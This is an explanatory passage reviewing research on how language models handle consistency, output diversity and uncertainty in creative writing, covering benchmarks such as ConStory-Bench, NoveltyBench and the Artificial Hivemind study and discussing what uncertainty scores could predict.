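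The language models did much better on short stories, but they also made mistakes that the students rarely made. They treated a character's bluff as a contradiction, lost track of which characters were alive, and sometimes mistook magic in a fairy tale for a logical error. The students' errors mostly came from overlooking details. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better, particularly on the long stories.

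Sclar and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second query to verify its findings, to check stories that models had written. It reported an error in 14 per cent of the original fairy tales and in 27 to 53 per cent of modern retellings. The detector makes mistakes, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages. Summaries also contained more apparent errors than the originals. In one original, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep and he chases a prince. The summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while asleep. A filter that deleted low-scoring claims from fiction could easily introduce the same kind of error.

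Longer works are harder to assess. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, which uses a language model to find contradictions and quote the passages that prove them. Its main measure is the number of errors per 10,000 words. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) points out that this measure works for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words but not for those of 50,000 or more, because a judge that reads the whole text can't list every contradiction. If the judge reported eight errors in a story of 10,000 words and 20 in a novel of 100,000, the rates would be 8 and 2, and the novel would look four times as consistent even if the judge had missed most of its errors.

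### Sameness as the problem

One alternative to treating variety as an error is to compare it with the variety among human writers. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) did this with 759 story prompts, each with at least five human stories. They measured how much the human stories differed in words, grammar and meaning, then did the same for samples from GPT-2, a 2019 model that they had trained further on such stories. GPT-2's samples varied somewhat more than the human stories. A translation model's samples varied less than human translations. For example, ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, while all ten of the model's samples used the same phrase.

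Comparing a model's uncertainty with human variety can show whether its outputs vary too much or too little for a task. But a model could match human variety and still write badly, and Giulianelli and colleagues note that the best amount of variety for an application may differ from the human amount.

Chat models are more often criticized for too little variety. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) had 20 models answer 1,100 prompts ten times each and counted the distinct answers. Many of the prompts were creative, but others asked for opinions, random choices or one fact out of many. Two answers counted as distinct only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different names would therefore count as one answer, though an entailment model would probably count them as two.

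The benchmark also combines variety with quality. A user reads the first answer and continues to each further one with probability $p$, and a repeat is worth nothing. With $u_i$ for the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, the value of $k$ answers is

$$\mathrm{utility}_k = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is new}]\;u_i$$

At the benchmark's setting of $p = 0.8$, ten copies of a perfect poem have a utility of 2.24, while ten different poems of quality 3 have a utility of 3. That ranking suits someone looking for ideas but not someone who needs one good poem.

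| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama-3.2-1B gave the most varied answers but had lower utility than GPT-4o, so its individual answers must have been much worse. An uncertainty score based on the spread of samples would rate it the least certain of the five models, but wouldn't show whether its answers varied because they were creative or because the model was bad at the task.

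These counts are approximate because they rely on a trained classifier to identify distinct answers. The paper reports the classifier's agreement with human labels as 79 per cent in one place and 71 per cent in another.

The amount of variety also depends on how the user asks for it. On the 100 prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote, three leading models gave less varied answers than eight of the researchers did. When the models were given their previous answers and told to produce a different one, their answers were about as varied as the researchers'. Low entropy across independent samples therefore doesn't mean that a model can't produce other answers.

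Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, report that different models also give similar responses. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the responses' embeddings. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river.

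It is unclear how much of this sameness is real. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity, presumably because they shared a topic and a format. Pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither study collected human responses to the same prompts, so nobody knows how similar human writers would have been.

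The criticism also applies to uncertainty scores that measure similarity between samples, including those that did well in translation. Under such a score, two original poems could count as agreeing because both are 14 lines about the sea.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label what each of 750 new responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, the entropy was 0.62 nats, equivalent to 1.86 equally common comparisons. Such low entropy would be a reason to trust the usual answer in factual work, but here it indicates a cliché.

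### What uncertainty could predict

Views differ on whether uncertainty scores have a target in creative writing. A general-purpose score for a poem doesn't, because a score of 0.8 has to be the probability of something, and "this poem is correct" isn't an event that anyone can observe. But a score can be useful if it predicts a more specific outcome, such as a broken constraint, a contradiction, a low rating or a split among readers.

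Constraints are the easiest target to define. If three of ten sampled stories exceed a word limit, the next attempt has roughly a 30 per cent chance of doing so. But once a story exists, counting its words is easier and more reliable than using any uncertainty score. Prediction is more useful before the model has finished writing, or for constraints that a program can't check by counting, such as "in the voice of a tired detective". *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) cites work by Heo and colleagues on how well models estimate their uncertainty when following instructions, a question that extends beyond creative tasks.

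Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence on contradictions, finding that consistency errors tend to occur in passages where the model's word-level entropy is higher. They also found more errors around the middle of stories, so a useful score would have to predict errors better than position alone. As with the entropy spikes in mathematics, it is unclear how many errors an entropy threshold would catch. Entropy should also be high when a model names an invented city, so false alarms are likely where a writer has the most freedom.

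*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing uncertainty scores on creative writing itself, and its target is quality. Sui used 28 open models and stories by professional writers, including fiction from *The New Yorker*. Each model was given a story up to a certain sentence and wrote the next one. Sui then measured how improbable the model's sentence and the writer's original sentence were under that model. By the main word-level measure, the writer's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising.

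Some of that gap comes from the design, because a model's own samples tend to be probable under that model. To remove this advantage, Sui prefers to measure how much the preceding story raises the probability of the new sentence. This probably doesn't remove it completely, since the model generated its sentence based on the story. Sui also reports a check with a separate scoring model.

A reward model trained on experts' preferences gave slightly higher ratings to the more surprising passages. The average rank correlation was 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models' own. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in rank, although Sui calls the relationship strong in the conclusion. Even so, the direction differs from translation, where rejecting the most uncertain outputs raises average quality. Rejecting the most surprising story continuations would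 lower it very slightly, at least according to this reward model. No readers rated the passages, so the result can't show what people would prefer.

For each of 50 open-ended requests, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 responses from 1 to 5. They compared the average ratings with scores from reward models, language-model judges and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. All three kinds of score matched the average ratings less well for responses the raters disagreed about.

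Part of that drop may be statistical. If 25 ratings are spread evenly over the five points of the scale, the average is 3, so the responses that divide readers most have averages close together in the middle. That makes them harder to rank with any score. The same problem affects a second result, that the scores did worse on responses of similar average quality.

The study also doesn't test whether uncertainty predicts disagreement, though its data would allow it. A researcher could compute the entropy of the 25 ratings for each response and compare it with the response's perplexity or with the spread of the model's samples. The spread might be a poor predictor, because it is measured across many responses to a prompt, while the ratings apply to a single response. Nearly everyone may like all ten of the very different poems a model writes for one prompt, and readers may disagree about a poem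 that the model writes every time.
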